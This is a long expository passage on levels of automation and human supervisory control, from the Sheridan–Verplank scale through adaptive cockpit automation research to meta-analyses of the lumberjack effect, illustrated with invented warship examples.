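Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared SUPERMAN with four ways of controlling the same arm by hand. The crudest used switches to drive each movement at a chosen speed, and a joystick did the same more conveniently. In the other two, the slave arm copied the movements of a master arm. One of these had force feedback, which let the operator feel resistance. Operators watched the work on television through one or two cameras.

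Seven operators took part. Brooks himself had more than 200 hours of practice, four well-trained operators averaged 20 hours, and two beginners had three hours. They repeated each experiment five times, for a total of 680 runs.

| Task | Experienced or trained operators | Manual methods faster than supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | 2 | Master-slave with force feedback |
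| Put the tool back | 2 | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | 2 | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | 3 | Master-slave, with or without force feedback |
| Open or close a valve | 1 | None with one camera; the easier methods with two |
| Fill a bucket by digging | 1 | Master-slave, with or without force feedback |

Supervisory control outperformed the switches and the joystick on most tasks, and beginners gained the most from it. Operators also generally made fewer errors with it, though sometimes only slightly fewer than with force feedback. But people sorting blocks occasionally made one new kind of mistake, pressing the wrong button and sending a block to the wrong bucket.

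Brooks and Sheridan conclude that supervisory control improved on every manual method except master-slave with force feedback. In their sorting and digging tests, however, the master-slave arm was faster than supervisory control even without force feedback. Picking up a block requires little sense of touch, and the operators moved more fluently than the computer, which followed fixed paths.

The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. Only Brooks did the valve and digging tasks. For the nut and the valve, the experimenters did not time complete supervisory runs. They measured how long an operator took to reach the nut or valve by hand, and added the time the computer always took for the rest:

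$$T_{\text{supervisory}} = t_{\text{locate}} + t_{\text{computer}}.$$

This is reasonable if the program always works and the operator loses no time handing over. It also leaves out the time needed to write the program. Sheridan and Verplank had suggested that supervisory control would be slower for simple jobs, where giving instructions takes longer than doing the work, and faster above some level of complexity. Brooks looked for this crossover in his data but could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

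None of the trials included a delay or a slow picture, although those were the main reasons for inventing supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan argued that leaving them out made the test harder to pass, since a bad link can only make manual control worse. They are probably right about the time a job takes, but a bad link also makes it harder for a supervisor to notice that a program has gone wrong. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, tested their own computer-assisted arm with no delay and with a three-second delay, and found an advantage for supervisory control in both cases. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of a system that traded control, also reports shorter times than under manual control.

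### The ten levels in their original form

The experiments compared manual control with one kind of automation. Sheridan and Verplank also wanted to describe the range between a person deciding everything and a computer deciding everything, so they drew up a table of ten levels. The table covers a single elementary step in a decision and divides it into smaller tasks. The person or the computer gets the options, selects one, approves the selection and starts the action, and the computer may tell the person what it did.

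| Level | Gets the options | Selects | Approves | Starts the action | Computer tells the person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | – | Person | – |
| 2 | Computer | Person | – | Person | – |
| 3 | Computer | Computer suggests; person may choose differently | – | Person | – |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Person | Person | – |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Person | Computer, if the person approves | – |
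| 6 | Computer | Computer | Person, who can stop it in time | Computer, if the person approves or does not object | – |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | – | Computer | Always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | – | Computer | If the person asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | – | Computer | If the computer decides he should know |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer, if it decides the job should be done | If the computer decides he should know |

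At level 1, the person does the whole job "up to the point of turning it over to the computer ...", which is different from working by hand. This makes sense for an undersea arm, where even the simplest order passes through a computer. An operator who decides to remove a nut and presses the button that starts SUPERMAN's program is at level 1 for that decision.

Most readers know the scale from a shorter version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. That version significantly changed five of the ten levels.

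| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and the computer carries it out | The computer gives no help at all |
| 3 | The computer suggests one option | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one option |
| 6 | The computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The person has a restricted time for a veto |
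| 10 | The computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

A system that recommends one option and leaves the operator free to choose another is therefore at level 3 in the first version and level 4 in the second. Two researchers can give the same equipment different numbers while agreeing on what it does. The change at level 6 is more serious for weapons, because a designer has to provide "plenty of time", while a restricted time could be two seconds.

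### The radar contact on the scale

Each of the six functions in the radar example involves its own decisions, so a level of automation applies to a single decision, such as how to respond to the contact, rather than to the handling of the contact as a whole. Suppose the software has classed the contact as an attacking aircraft.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | Software lists the possible responses, such as a radio warning, a change of course or a missile. The officer picks one and orders it. |
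| 5 | Software picks the missile and prepares it. It launches only if the officer consents. |
| 6 | Software picks the missile and announces a launch in 20 seconds. It launches unless the officer stops it. |
| 8 | Software picks the missile and launches. The officer finds out by asking. |

Between levels 2 and 5 the officer stops choosing the action, though he can still refuse it. At level 8 the system launches the missile before he has any part in the decision.

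An attentive officer would get the same result from levels 5 and 6, but the results may differ if he is busy with another contact. Let $q$ be the chance that he does not respond in time, and $h$ the chance that a contact the software selects as a target is hostile. Assume that he is always right when he responds. His silence leaves an attack unanswered with probability $qh$ at level 5, and lets the ship fire on something harmless with probability $q(1-h)$ at level 6. If $q$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 0.9, those chances are 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

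Level 6 gives fewer errors with these numbers, but each may be an attack on an airliner. If $h$ falls to 0.5, as it might near a busy air route, the two chances of error are equal at 5 per cent. Which level is better therefore depends on where the ship is and how much worse one mistake is than the other, and the scale accounts for neither. A shorter countdown also raises $q$, because it gives the officer less chance to respond.

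### What kind of scale it is

The steps between levels differ in kind, although the numbering makes each look like a small increase in automation. From level 1 to 2, the computer takes over finding the options. From 3 to 4, the person's choice narrows from any option to yes or no. From 5 to 6, the division of work stays the same, and the only change is that the computer acts unless the person stops it, instead of waiting for approval. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer does the same job, and only what the person is told about it differs. At level 10, the computer may do less than at level 9, because it can decide not to act.

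The levels therefore give an order at most. Nothing supports treating the distance from 2 to 3 as equal to the distance from 6 to 7, so an average level of 4.5 for a whole ship would have no clear meaning.

Whether the levels form an ordering depends on what a higher number is supposed to measure. The scale works fairly well as a ranking of how little say the person has. It works less well as a ranking of how much the machine does, because levels 7 to 9 would tie. If it ranked the person's workload, level 6 could mean more work than level 5 for an officer who has to watch several countdowns at once.

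The scale also leaves out many arrangements. Suppose that on one ship an officer selects the missile and the software decides when to launch it, while on another the software selects and the officer decides when to launch. Starting is automated on the first ship and selecting on the second, so neither ship is more automated in every respect. The scale puts the second ship at level 4 but has no level for the first. Designers could hand over control of the five verbs one at a time in $5! = 120$ different orders, and the ten levels roughly follow one of them.

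These are defects if the table is a measuring instrument, but the 1978 report probably did not present it as one. The table describes ways of dividing a decision and gives no rule for choosing among them. The MIT group admitted that no quantitative theory lay behind its related scheme of sharing and trading, but had found the scheme useful for thinking about what kinds of computer help to build. The ten levels serve that purpose well, because a designer who goes through them has to specify who approves an action and what happens if nobody answers.

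The ten levels divide automation much more finely than the four air-traffic systems of 1951, but they do not cover failures, which were the 1951 group's main worry about human monitors. An officer at level 7 might see every contact and be ready to step in, or he might be asleep.

Even for a single job, the level depends on which decision the designer is considering. When SUPERMAN's operator orders it to remove a nut, the decision to remove the nut is at level 1. After every half-turn, the computer decides alone whether the nut is off, while the screen shows which line of the program it has reached, so that decision is closer to level 7.

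## Levels for each stage of a task, and levels that change during use

The ten-level table puts a whole decision at one level, and designers normally fix that level before anyone uses the system. The engineer William Rouse had questioned fixed divisions of work before the table appeared, and the Navy later spent several years testing his alternative for fighter cockpits. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single level with four, one for each stage of a task.

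### Rouse's case for changing the division

Rouse was frustrated with the Fitts list. In a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, he asked why a function should belong to only one performer when either a person or a computer could often do it acceptably. Under Price's chart, the designer allocates such functions on other grounds. Rouse wanted to leave them unassigned until the system was in use, and then assign them according to the operator's workload.

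He described a pilot with several jobs by means of queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The pilot is like a single clerk, and the events that need his attention are the customers. Suppose a radar operator takes 20 seconds on average to identify a contact, so that he can handle $\mu = 3$ a minute, and that contacts arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a minute. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a contact's arrival to its identification is

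$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

With one contact a minute, the average time is 30 seconds. With 2.7 a minute, it is 200 seconds, although the work has less than tripled. If software takes half the contacts during the rush, the operator's share falls to 1.35 a minute and the average time falls to about 36 seconds. Under a static allocation, the designer has to give half the work to the software all day or accept the delay in a raid.

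Walden and Rouse tested a queueing model in 1978 on people who flew a simulated aircraft while dealing with events in its subsystems. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the model's predictions of how people handled the subsystems as realistic. People took longer over each event when they also had to fly, but a harder flight path did not slow them further.

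Rouse recalled that pilots' comments ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule" when his group first described the idea to them in 1974 and 1975. By 1987 he found them quite positive but still conservative.

### The Navy's cockpit programme

The Navy's aircraft-development centre at Warminster, Pennsylvania, took up the idea in a programme called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits. According to Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, pilots could not use their aircraft's full potential, partly because they could not process all the information in time. The programme aimed to find out whether adaptive automation helped, and to write guidelines for designers. Psychologists at the Catholic University of America and the University of Minnesota did many of the experiments, and NASA shared the cost of some.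 Rouse also contributed by co-writing *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems* (Andes and Rouse, 1992), a report for the same Navy department.

The 1992 report on theory began with the problems of static automation. J. W. McDaniel's work on fighter cockpits had identified one of them. A pilot who continuously watches an automatic system can step in about a second after it fails, but a pilot busy with something else needs several seconds, and the aircraft may be lost in that time. The pilot therefore cannot safely look away, so the automation saves him no attention. Pilots also risked losing track of what the aircraft was doing and, as the 1951 group had warned, losing their manual skill.

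There was little experimental evidence for these problems. Wickens and Kessel began studying them with Air Force support in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures* (1977). In their 1981 experiment, people noticed a change in a control system more slowly when they only watched it than when they also steered. But when Fuld, Liu and Wickens replaced steering with a sorting task, people who only watched caught more errors, though they had already seen the same errors while sorting by hand, which may have helped. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the harm might occur only in continuous tracking, and admitted that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits of adaptive automation.

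### What should trigger a change

Parasuraman and colleagues described four ways a system can determine when to change the division of work. The table applies them to a warship whose software can take over tracking.

| Trigger | When the software takes over | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A contact comes within a set range | Simple, and follows existing tactics | Ignores how busy the operator is |
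| Measured workload or performance | The operator's tracks lag too far behind the echoes | Responds to the individual and to surprises | Only as good as the measurement |
| Physiological signs | Brain signals or heart rhythm suggest overload | Gives readings even when the operator presses no buttons | Costly, intrusive and unproven in a cockpit |
| Model of the operator | The model predicts that the current tasks will overload him | Designers can build it beforehand | Only as good as the theory, and may need many models |

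Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air-defence system, already used a simple version of the event trigger. The ship's commander set rules, called doctrine, to suit local conditions. In manual mode, operators did everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepared a missile when a given event occurred, such as an enemy aircraft coming within a set range, but an operator still had to press the fire button. In fully automatic mode, the system responded without an operator. Designers kept the rules few so that mission planners could understand their consequences, though Parasuraman and colleagues warned that even a small set might interact in unforeseen ways.

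Measuring workload would address the operator's actual difficulty and let a superior pilot keep tasks that an average pilot had to give up. But the measure has to identify the kind of load. A pilot with too much to look at may still cope well with spoken information, so a system that detects only "high workload" may take away the wrong task.

Physiological measures are harder to interpret. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any task, but a brain response of 15 microvolts can't be interpreted without details of the task and the recording. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had nonetheless sponsored work in the 1970s on a "biocybernetic" channel between pilot and aircraft, and the Warminster researchers took the idea seriously. They also suggested combining triggers, for example by measuring workload but letting certain events override the result.

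### Who has authority to switch

When a trigger indicates that a change might help, designers still have to decide whether the system may make it without the pilot's approval. Barnes and Grossman, writing for the Navy in 1985, distinguished "executive" logic, under which the pilot makes the final decision, from "emergency" logic, under which the system goes ahead. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the pilot's consent wherever possible, with exceptions for immediate threats to life. However, requiring consent gives pilots another decision to make when they are already overloaded.

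In one Warminster-sponsored experiment, people performed three cockpit tasks on a computer. In some sessions they decided when to hand over one of the tasks, steering a target symbol, for two minutes at a time. In other sessions the computer decided, copying another participant's choices so that the number and timing of switches matched. According to Morrison, a preliminary analysis showed that performance fell slightly under both arrangements, but less when the person decided.

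Another experiment in the programme, by Harris, Hancock and Arthur at Minnesota, supports the opposite conclusion. Participants could switch on automatic steering whenever they liked during two twenty-minute periods. Their average error in managing fuel rose from 522 gallons in the first period to 1,178 in the second, when they were more tired, but their average use of the automation fell from 280 seconds to 168. That drop was not statistically significant, because people differed so much, but those who managed fuel worst in the second period seldom used the automation. The Minnesota team concluded that a system should probably start the automation itself when a pilot is tired.

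The two findings are compatible. Operators may choose better moments to switch while they are alert but may fail to ask for help once exhausted. A designer could let the operator decide in normal conditions and have the system step in when the operator's performance falls below a set standard. The programme had not tested that combination by 1993.

### Watching a machine that sometimes fails

The programme's best-known experiments concern monitoring, which the 1951 group had thought unsuitable for people. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults aged 19 to 43. The participants steered a symbol with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while software watched four engine gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge moved off centre. The software usually detected and corrected the fault. When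 it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

For half the participants, the software caught faults at a constant rate, 14 of the 16 in every ten-minute block for some and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates. Everyone did four half-hour sessions, and in the last twenty minutes the software stopped catching faults.

Participants whose software had constant reliability caught only about 32 per cent of the faults it missed, although people caught over 75 per cent when they watched the gauges without its help. Participants whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80 per cent after the fourth block. In the constant-reliability group, it made no significant difference whether the software was good or poor, so its regularity rather than its accuracy seems to have led people to stop checking. This group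 improved when the software failed completely, but never caught up with the other.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, reported that people detected failures very efficiently when their only task was to watch the gauges, no matter how reliable the software was. So the problem arose when the person monitoring also had other work, as pilots do. The Navy and NASA supported the research.

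"Complacency" may be too strong a word. The experimenters had told participants that the monitoring would be automatic and that they should concentrate on steering and fuel, so a person who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants with variable software received the same ones.

Poor monitoring also doesn't mean that automation made the whole system worse. If the software catches a share $r$ of the faults and the person catches a share $h$ of the rest, together they catch

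$$P = r + (1-r)h.$$

With $h = 0.32$, the better software and its inattentive monitor catch about 92 per cent, well above the 75 per cent that a person caught alone. The poorer software and its monitor catch 70 per cent, so a person would do better without that software. If the software stops working, $P$ falls to $h$.

### Ten minutes of manual work

The researchers then tried having people monitor the gauges again for a short time. In an early account in Morrison, eighteen people without flying experience performed the same three tasks for three half-hour sessions. For one group, the software monitored the gauges throughout. A second group took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, because a model of performance predicted that their attention would have declined by then. Members of a third group took over only if their own detection record had fallen below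 a standard.

All the groups detected about 35 per cent of the software's failures during the first forty minutes. After the manual period, when the software was running the task again, the two adaptive groups detected an average of about 62 per cent. The journal version, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), also reported better detection in both adaptive groups. The Navy and NASA funded the earlier tests.

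The improvement faded over the following blocks. When another group took over the gauges twice, half an hour apart, its detection stayed higher. A designer could therefore schedule short manual periods to keep monitoring above a chosen standard, and schedule them more often if the standard is higher.

Trained pilots showed the same pattern, with higher detection rates. In one comparison, eight pilots caught about 70 per cent of faults when working manually and about 55 per cent of the faults that the software missed. They also detected more faults after a period of manual work.

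These results are better evidence for occasional manual work than for any sophisticated rule about when to start it. Another account of the study puts the standard for the third group at 57 per cent, far above the 35 per cent that people were averaging, so most of that group probably got the same manual period as everyone in the second. The experiment also did not separate the benefit of doing the job by hand from the benefit of any interruption, which matters because Mackworth's subjects had revived after a telephone call.

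### The cost of switching

If changing the division of work disrupts the operator, an adaptive system that switches often may do more harm than good. In an experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported alongside the one on reliability, another 24 people worked manually for ten minutes, with one task automated for the next ten, and manually again for the last ten. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, although practice reduced the benefit. Performance did not drop significantly when people returned to manual work.

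In the experiment on authority, participants switched three to ten times in twenty minutes, and performance was worse where there were more switches. Some participants may have switched often because they were already struggling, so this does not prove that switching worsened performance. Still, it is a good reason not to build a system that reacts to every small change in workload.

A wide gap between the workload at which software takes over a task and the workload at which it hands the task back helps prevent frequent switching. If software takes over tracking at six contacts and returns it at five, an operator may gain and lose the job every few seconds when the number hovers around there. If it takes over at eight and returns the job at four, small fluctuations don't change who does the tracking, but the operator sometimes has help he no longer needs.

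A more dangerous problem is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. If he thinks the software is still tracking a contact that it has just returned to him, nobody is tracking it. There are fewer opportunities for mode confusion in a static system.

Defenders of adaptive automation reply that good warnings and clear displays can prevent it. One of the thirteen guidelines in Morrison recommends screens that let the pilot act directly on pictured objects, because in experiments at the Naval Research Laboratory, these eased the return to manual control. The reply is reasonable, but the tests of switching at Warminster do little to confirm it, because the experimenters used the screen to announce every computer-controlled switch in advance. The results don't show what happens when a busy pilot misses the announcement.

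The armed services remained interested in adaptive automation. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan listed it among ten challenges for people supervising networked forces. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes later Air Force research on shifting tasks according to workload or fatigue.

### A level for each of four stages

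Adaptive allocation changes the level of automation over time, but it does not specify which part of the work is automatic. The 2000 model divides a task into four stages, based on a simple account of how people process information: taking it in, making sense of it, choosing a response and carrying it out. A designer gives each stage its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the four levels together form the system's profile.

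| Stage | Radar functions | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detect | The operator points the radar and reads the raw echoes | Software steers the radar and hides echoes it classes as irrelevant |
| Analysing information | Track, identify | The operator plots the course and weighs the clues | Software predicts the course and assigns an identity |
| Deciding | Judge | The officer thinks of the responses and picks one | Software picks the response |
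| Acting | Act | A crew aims and fires | The weapon aims and fires by itself |

Assessing the result is not a separate stage, because it starts the sequence again with new information. The ten levels describe decisions and actions well but fit the two earlier stages badly, since filtering radar echoes, for example, produces no proposal for an officer to approve. For those stages, the model has only a range from low to high.

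NASA grants supported the paper, and its main application was air-traffic control, the problem Fitts and his colleagues had worked on in 1951. It also gives several military examples. THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, was highly automated in the first three stages but left people to carry out the response. A proposed system for combat aircraft would pull the aircraft up by itself if the pilot failed to avoid the ground, which put it at level 7 for decisions. The warning system in airliners is at level 4 because it only recommends the manoeuvre.

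The paper also drew on an air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury, who gave some people a computer's assessment of an aircraft and others its recommendation about what to do. When the computer was wrong, performance suffered more among those who had received recommendations. This is a reason to consider analysis and decision separately, because two kinds of advice that seem equally helpful when correct can do different amounts of harm when wrong.

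### Choosing the four levels

The design procedure begins with which stages to automate. The designer chooses a provisional level for each and then considers its effects on the person, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens called the primary criteria. There are four of them:

- mental workload, meaning how much of the operator's capacity the job takes up
- situation awareness, or how well he knows what is happening and what is likely to happen next
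- complacency, which here means failing to check a machine that is usually right
- skill degradation, the loss of abilities he no longer practises.

If a level does badly on these criteria, the designer changes it and checks again. The designer then applies the secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, but also others such as cost and legal liability. These may lead the designer to change the levels again.

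Unlike the comparison rule, this procedure is not based on which performer is better at a function. A machine may analyse radar data better than any operator and still get a lower level if its errors would go unnoticed. The paper accepted high levels of automation for the first two stages if the automation was reliable enough. For decisions with serious risks, it generally recommended going no higher than level 4, where the machine suggests a single option. It allowed higher levels where the operator would have no time to respond.

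The procedure includes no rule for combining the criteria. If more automation reduces workload but also reduces awareness, the designer has to judge which matters more in that system. Chapanis left designers with much the same difficulty in 1965, though the 2000 list specifies which effects on the operator they should measure.

### Two warships with the same average

Suppose two warships have the following invented profiles, with levels from 1 to 10.

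| Stage | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 8: software picks out the contacts | 2: an operator searches the screen |
| Analysing information | 8: software tracks and identifies them | 2: an operator does it with a few aids |
| Deciding | 2: software lists responses and the officer picks | 8: software picks and reports only if asked |
| Acting | 2: a crew aims and fires with simple aids | 8: the weapon aims and fires by itself |
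| Average | 5 | 5 |

The ships have the same average level of automation, but they fail in different ways. In a hypothetical case, each misidentifies 5 per cent of its contacts. On ship A, the officer sees the identity and the evidence for it before choosing a response. If he catches 60 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of contacts go forward with a wrong identity. On ship B, the software acts on whatever the operator enters, so all 5 per cent go forward. If the officer on ship A grows used to correct identities and catches only 32 per cent of the errors, ship A's figure rises to 3.4 per cent.

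However, ship B is faster. Suppose ship A takes 5 seconds to detect and identify a contact, its officer takes 30 seconds to decide, and its crew takes 10 seconds to fire, for a total of 45 seconds. On ship B, the operator takes 30 seconds and the machine takes 2, for a total of 32. A missile that first appears 12 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds, so only ship B responds in time.

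Under the 2000 procedure, a designer would probably change both ships. Since firing on an airliner is irreversible, ship B's decision level should drop to 4, and the operator needs more help with analysis so that he can keep up in a raid. Ship A can have the weapon aim automatically once the officer has decided, which saves most of the crew's 10 seconds without giving the software any part in choosing the target. If the warning time is still too short, the designer has to choose between a higher decision level and a better radar.

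The level of automation can also change during use at some stages of a task and stay fixed at others. On a ship with adaptive automation, software might take over tracking and identification when there are many contacts, which would relieve the operator of routine work. The officer would keep the authority to fire at all times.

### Where the stages run together

People usually begin one stage before they finish the previous one. An officer who suspects an attack looks at the radar differently, asks for another radio call and reconsiders the contact's identity before he makes a final decision. His provisional decision affects what information he acquires, so the stages form a loop.

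Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens anticipated this objection. They called the four stages a gross simplification, accepted that real stages overlap and run in cycles, and argued only that the division was useful in practice. This is a fair defence of using the stages as a checklist, because a designer can ask what the machine does for detection and what it does for the decision even if the officer keeps going back and forth between them.

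It is less convincing as a defence of the levels themselves, because automation at one stage can determine the outcome of a later one. Suppose the software hides every contact slower than 50 metres a second to reduce clutter. This is nominally automation of acquisition, with all the decisions left to the officer, but he will never decide whether to fire on a slow drone because the software has removed it from the screen. The level of automation for decisions looks low only because the profile records the filter under acquisition. Designers can remedy this by tracing what each filter prevents people from considering and letting them bring back the raw echoes.

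Specialists have also doubted that the model describes skilled people in real control rooms. In a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted researchers to turn from constrained, artificial situations to the problems designers of working systems face. The Warminster experiments are open to the same criticism, since even the pilots who took part were watching four gauges on a desktop computer.

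## Whether levels of automation predict performance

Designers using the 2000 model must weigh each level's effects on the operator, so the model is useful only if they can predict those effects. Most researchers start by predicting that, as long as the automation works, a higher level will improve the combined performance of the operator and the automation and leave the operator with less to do. When the automation fails, they expect the operator to recover less well at a higher level than at a lower one. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

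The usual explanation is that an operator whose software tracks the contacts turns his attention to something else, so he knows less about the tracks when the software stops. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, calls this the automation conundrum: the better and more reliable the automation, the less likely its operator is to know what he needs to know to take over.

### What an experiment has to measure

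Experimenters test the prediction by having people do the same job at two or more levels of automation. They score performance while the automation works, then make it fail without warning and score how well people do the job by hand. They usually measure workload with a questionnaire, though some add a second task and treat good performance on it as a sign of spare capacity. They often measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking participants what is happening.

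Experimenters also have to decide which system is more automated. Many use the "degree of automation", which combines levels with the four stages of the 2000 model. A system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage, or if it also automates a later stage. This ranks most pairs of systems, but not the two invented warships in the previous section, because ship A automates the early stages heavily and ship B the late ones.

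A designer needs to know the size of the gains and losses as well as their direction. Let $g$ be what a higher level gains over a lower one when the automation works, $\ell$ what it loses when the automation fails, and $f$ the share of cases in which it fails. The higher level is better on average if

$$(1-f)\,g > f\,\ell, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < \frac{g}{g+\ell}.$$

Suppose extra automation raises the share of contacts identified correctly by 2 percentage points when the software works and lowers it by 38 points when the software fails. The extra automation is worth having only if the software fails on fewer than 5 per cent of contacts. If the loss is 18 points, the limit is 10 per cent.

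### Two experiments that disagree

In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley published an experiment with a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear material. Participants controlled it at five levels of automation, and the experimenters also measured how well participants controlled it by hand after the automation failed. Endsley and Kaber had published a similar experiment with a different control task in 1999.

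A later meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments, expressed both sets of results as a rank correlation called Kendall's $\tau$. To calculate it, an analyst compares the levels two at a time. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the more automated level scored higher on a measure, $D$ the number in which it scored lower, $T$ the number of ties and $n_0$ the total. Then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{n_0\,(n_0-T)}}.$$

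A value of 1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time. With three levels, if the measure is higher at the highest level than at the other two, and equal at those two, $\tau$ is $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2}$, or about 0.82.

| Measure | Predicted direction | Telerobot, 2000 | Control task, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Up | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Manual performance after a failure | Down | −0.41 | 0.03 |
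| Workload | Down | −0.78 | 0.80 |
| Situation awareness | Down | −0.63 | 0.60 |

The telerobot results match the predicted direction on all four measures. In the earlier experiment, more automation also improved routine performance, but it hardly affected manual performance after a failure. People working at higher levels of automation also reported more workload and knew more about the situation. The participants in both experiments were students with only one task, so neither training nor competing work explains the difference. The telerobot experiment shows that the trade-off can happen, but a designer who relied on it would have been wrong about the task in the earlier experiment.

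### Eighteen experiments together

The main evidence for the prediction is the meta-analysis that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014. Their paper *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* describes how they tested the lumberjack effect on the 18 suitable studies they could find. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the levels within each study and counted two levels as tied if they did not differ significantly on a measure.

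| Measure | Studies | Average $\tau$ | Results of single studies as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 no trend |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 1 better, 3 no clear trend |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | 0.29 | 3 better, 5 no trend |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 2 higher, 4 no trend |
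| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 2 better, 4 no trend |

The improvement in routine performance is the best-supported result. The drop in performance after a breakdown is also statistically significant, while the loss of situation awareness is right at the usual threshold of 0.05. For workload, the team reported a p-value of 0.056, but their test statistic, −1.28 from twelve studies, corresponds to about 0.11. These experiments therefore only weakly support the idea that people find more automated work easier.

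To find the point at which the losses grow, the team then selected six experiments in which the more automated system helped choose or carry out the action as well as analyse information. In these, the average $\tau$ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The team suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and advised designers who worry about failures to leave people some part in deciding and acting.

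The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments had measured manual performance after a breakdown, and members of the team had run both. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives the boundary some independent support. In its partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. That result concerns their alertness, though, and does not show how well they would recover from a failure.

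The meta-analysis also counts against Endsley and Kiris's 1995 suggestion that a medium level of automation is best. The team found no level below which designers could add automation without some risk to recovery from failures. It also did not find that clearer displays reduced the losses, although it had too few studies to rule this out. A more hopeful proposal, in slides hosted by NASA, is that showing operators what the automation is doing can reduce the harm from failures while keeping the benefits.

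A designer can't get $g$ and $\ell$ from these results because the team worked with ranks. In an experiment with two levels, any significant difference counts as 1 or −1, whether people lost 2 per cent of their speed or half of it. The measures also overlap somewhat. For certain studies, the team treated mistakes such as following the automation's wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. That makes it harder to show that poor awareness causes poor recovery, since both measures may record the same kind of mistake.

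### The shortage of trained operators

Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the meta-analysis could not support decisions about complex workplaces. Students took part in 14 of its 18 studies. The table gives the results of the other four.

| Participants | Job | Routine performance with more automation | Situation awareness | Manual performance after a breakdown |
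|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel without relevant expertise | Routing drones | Worse ($\tau$ = −0.82) | No trend | No data |
| Active-duty military personnel | Controlling several drones in a futuristic scenario | No trend | No trend | No data |
| Air-traffic controllers | Managing traffic in a simulator of medium realism | No trend | No trend | No trend |
| Airline pilots | Flying a full simulator | Better ($\tau$ = 1) | No data | No data |

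Jamieson and Skraaning saw little sign of the predicted pattern here, and they were right about routine performance. But only the experiment with controllers tested recovery from failure, so the table provides little evidence about it. A zero in the table can also mean either that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

Trained operators probably behave differently from students. A student learns the task in a few hours and mostly does it as instructed. An experienced controller changes how he works as he gets busier, putting off less urgent jobs or settling for a solution that is good enough. He might therefore get the same results at two different levels of automation by adapting to each.

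The objection also concerned more than the participants. Price had found that the human performance data needed to allocate functions did not exist, and wrote in 1985 that they probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning thought levels of automation had the same problem and, like Jordan, suspected that the cause was faulty concepts rather than too few facts.

### The replies

Kaber had started this exchange with a paper in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that itself criticized the evidence, agreeing that individual experiments contradicted one another. He proposed describing in more detail how people respond at each level, so that designers could look up the likely effects. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he defended levels as handy and as the best tool researchers could offer, and argued that nobody should discard them without a replacement. They answered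 that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and doubted that finer categories would improve it.

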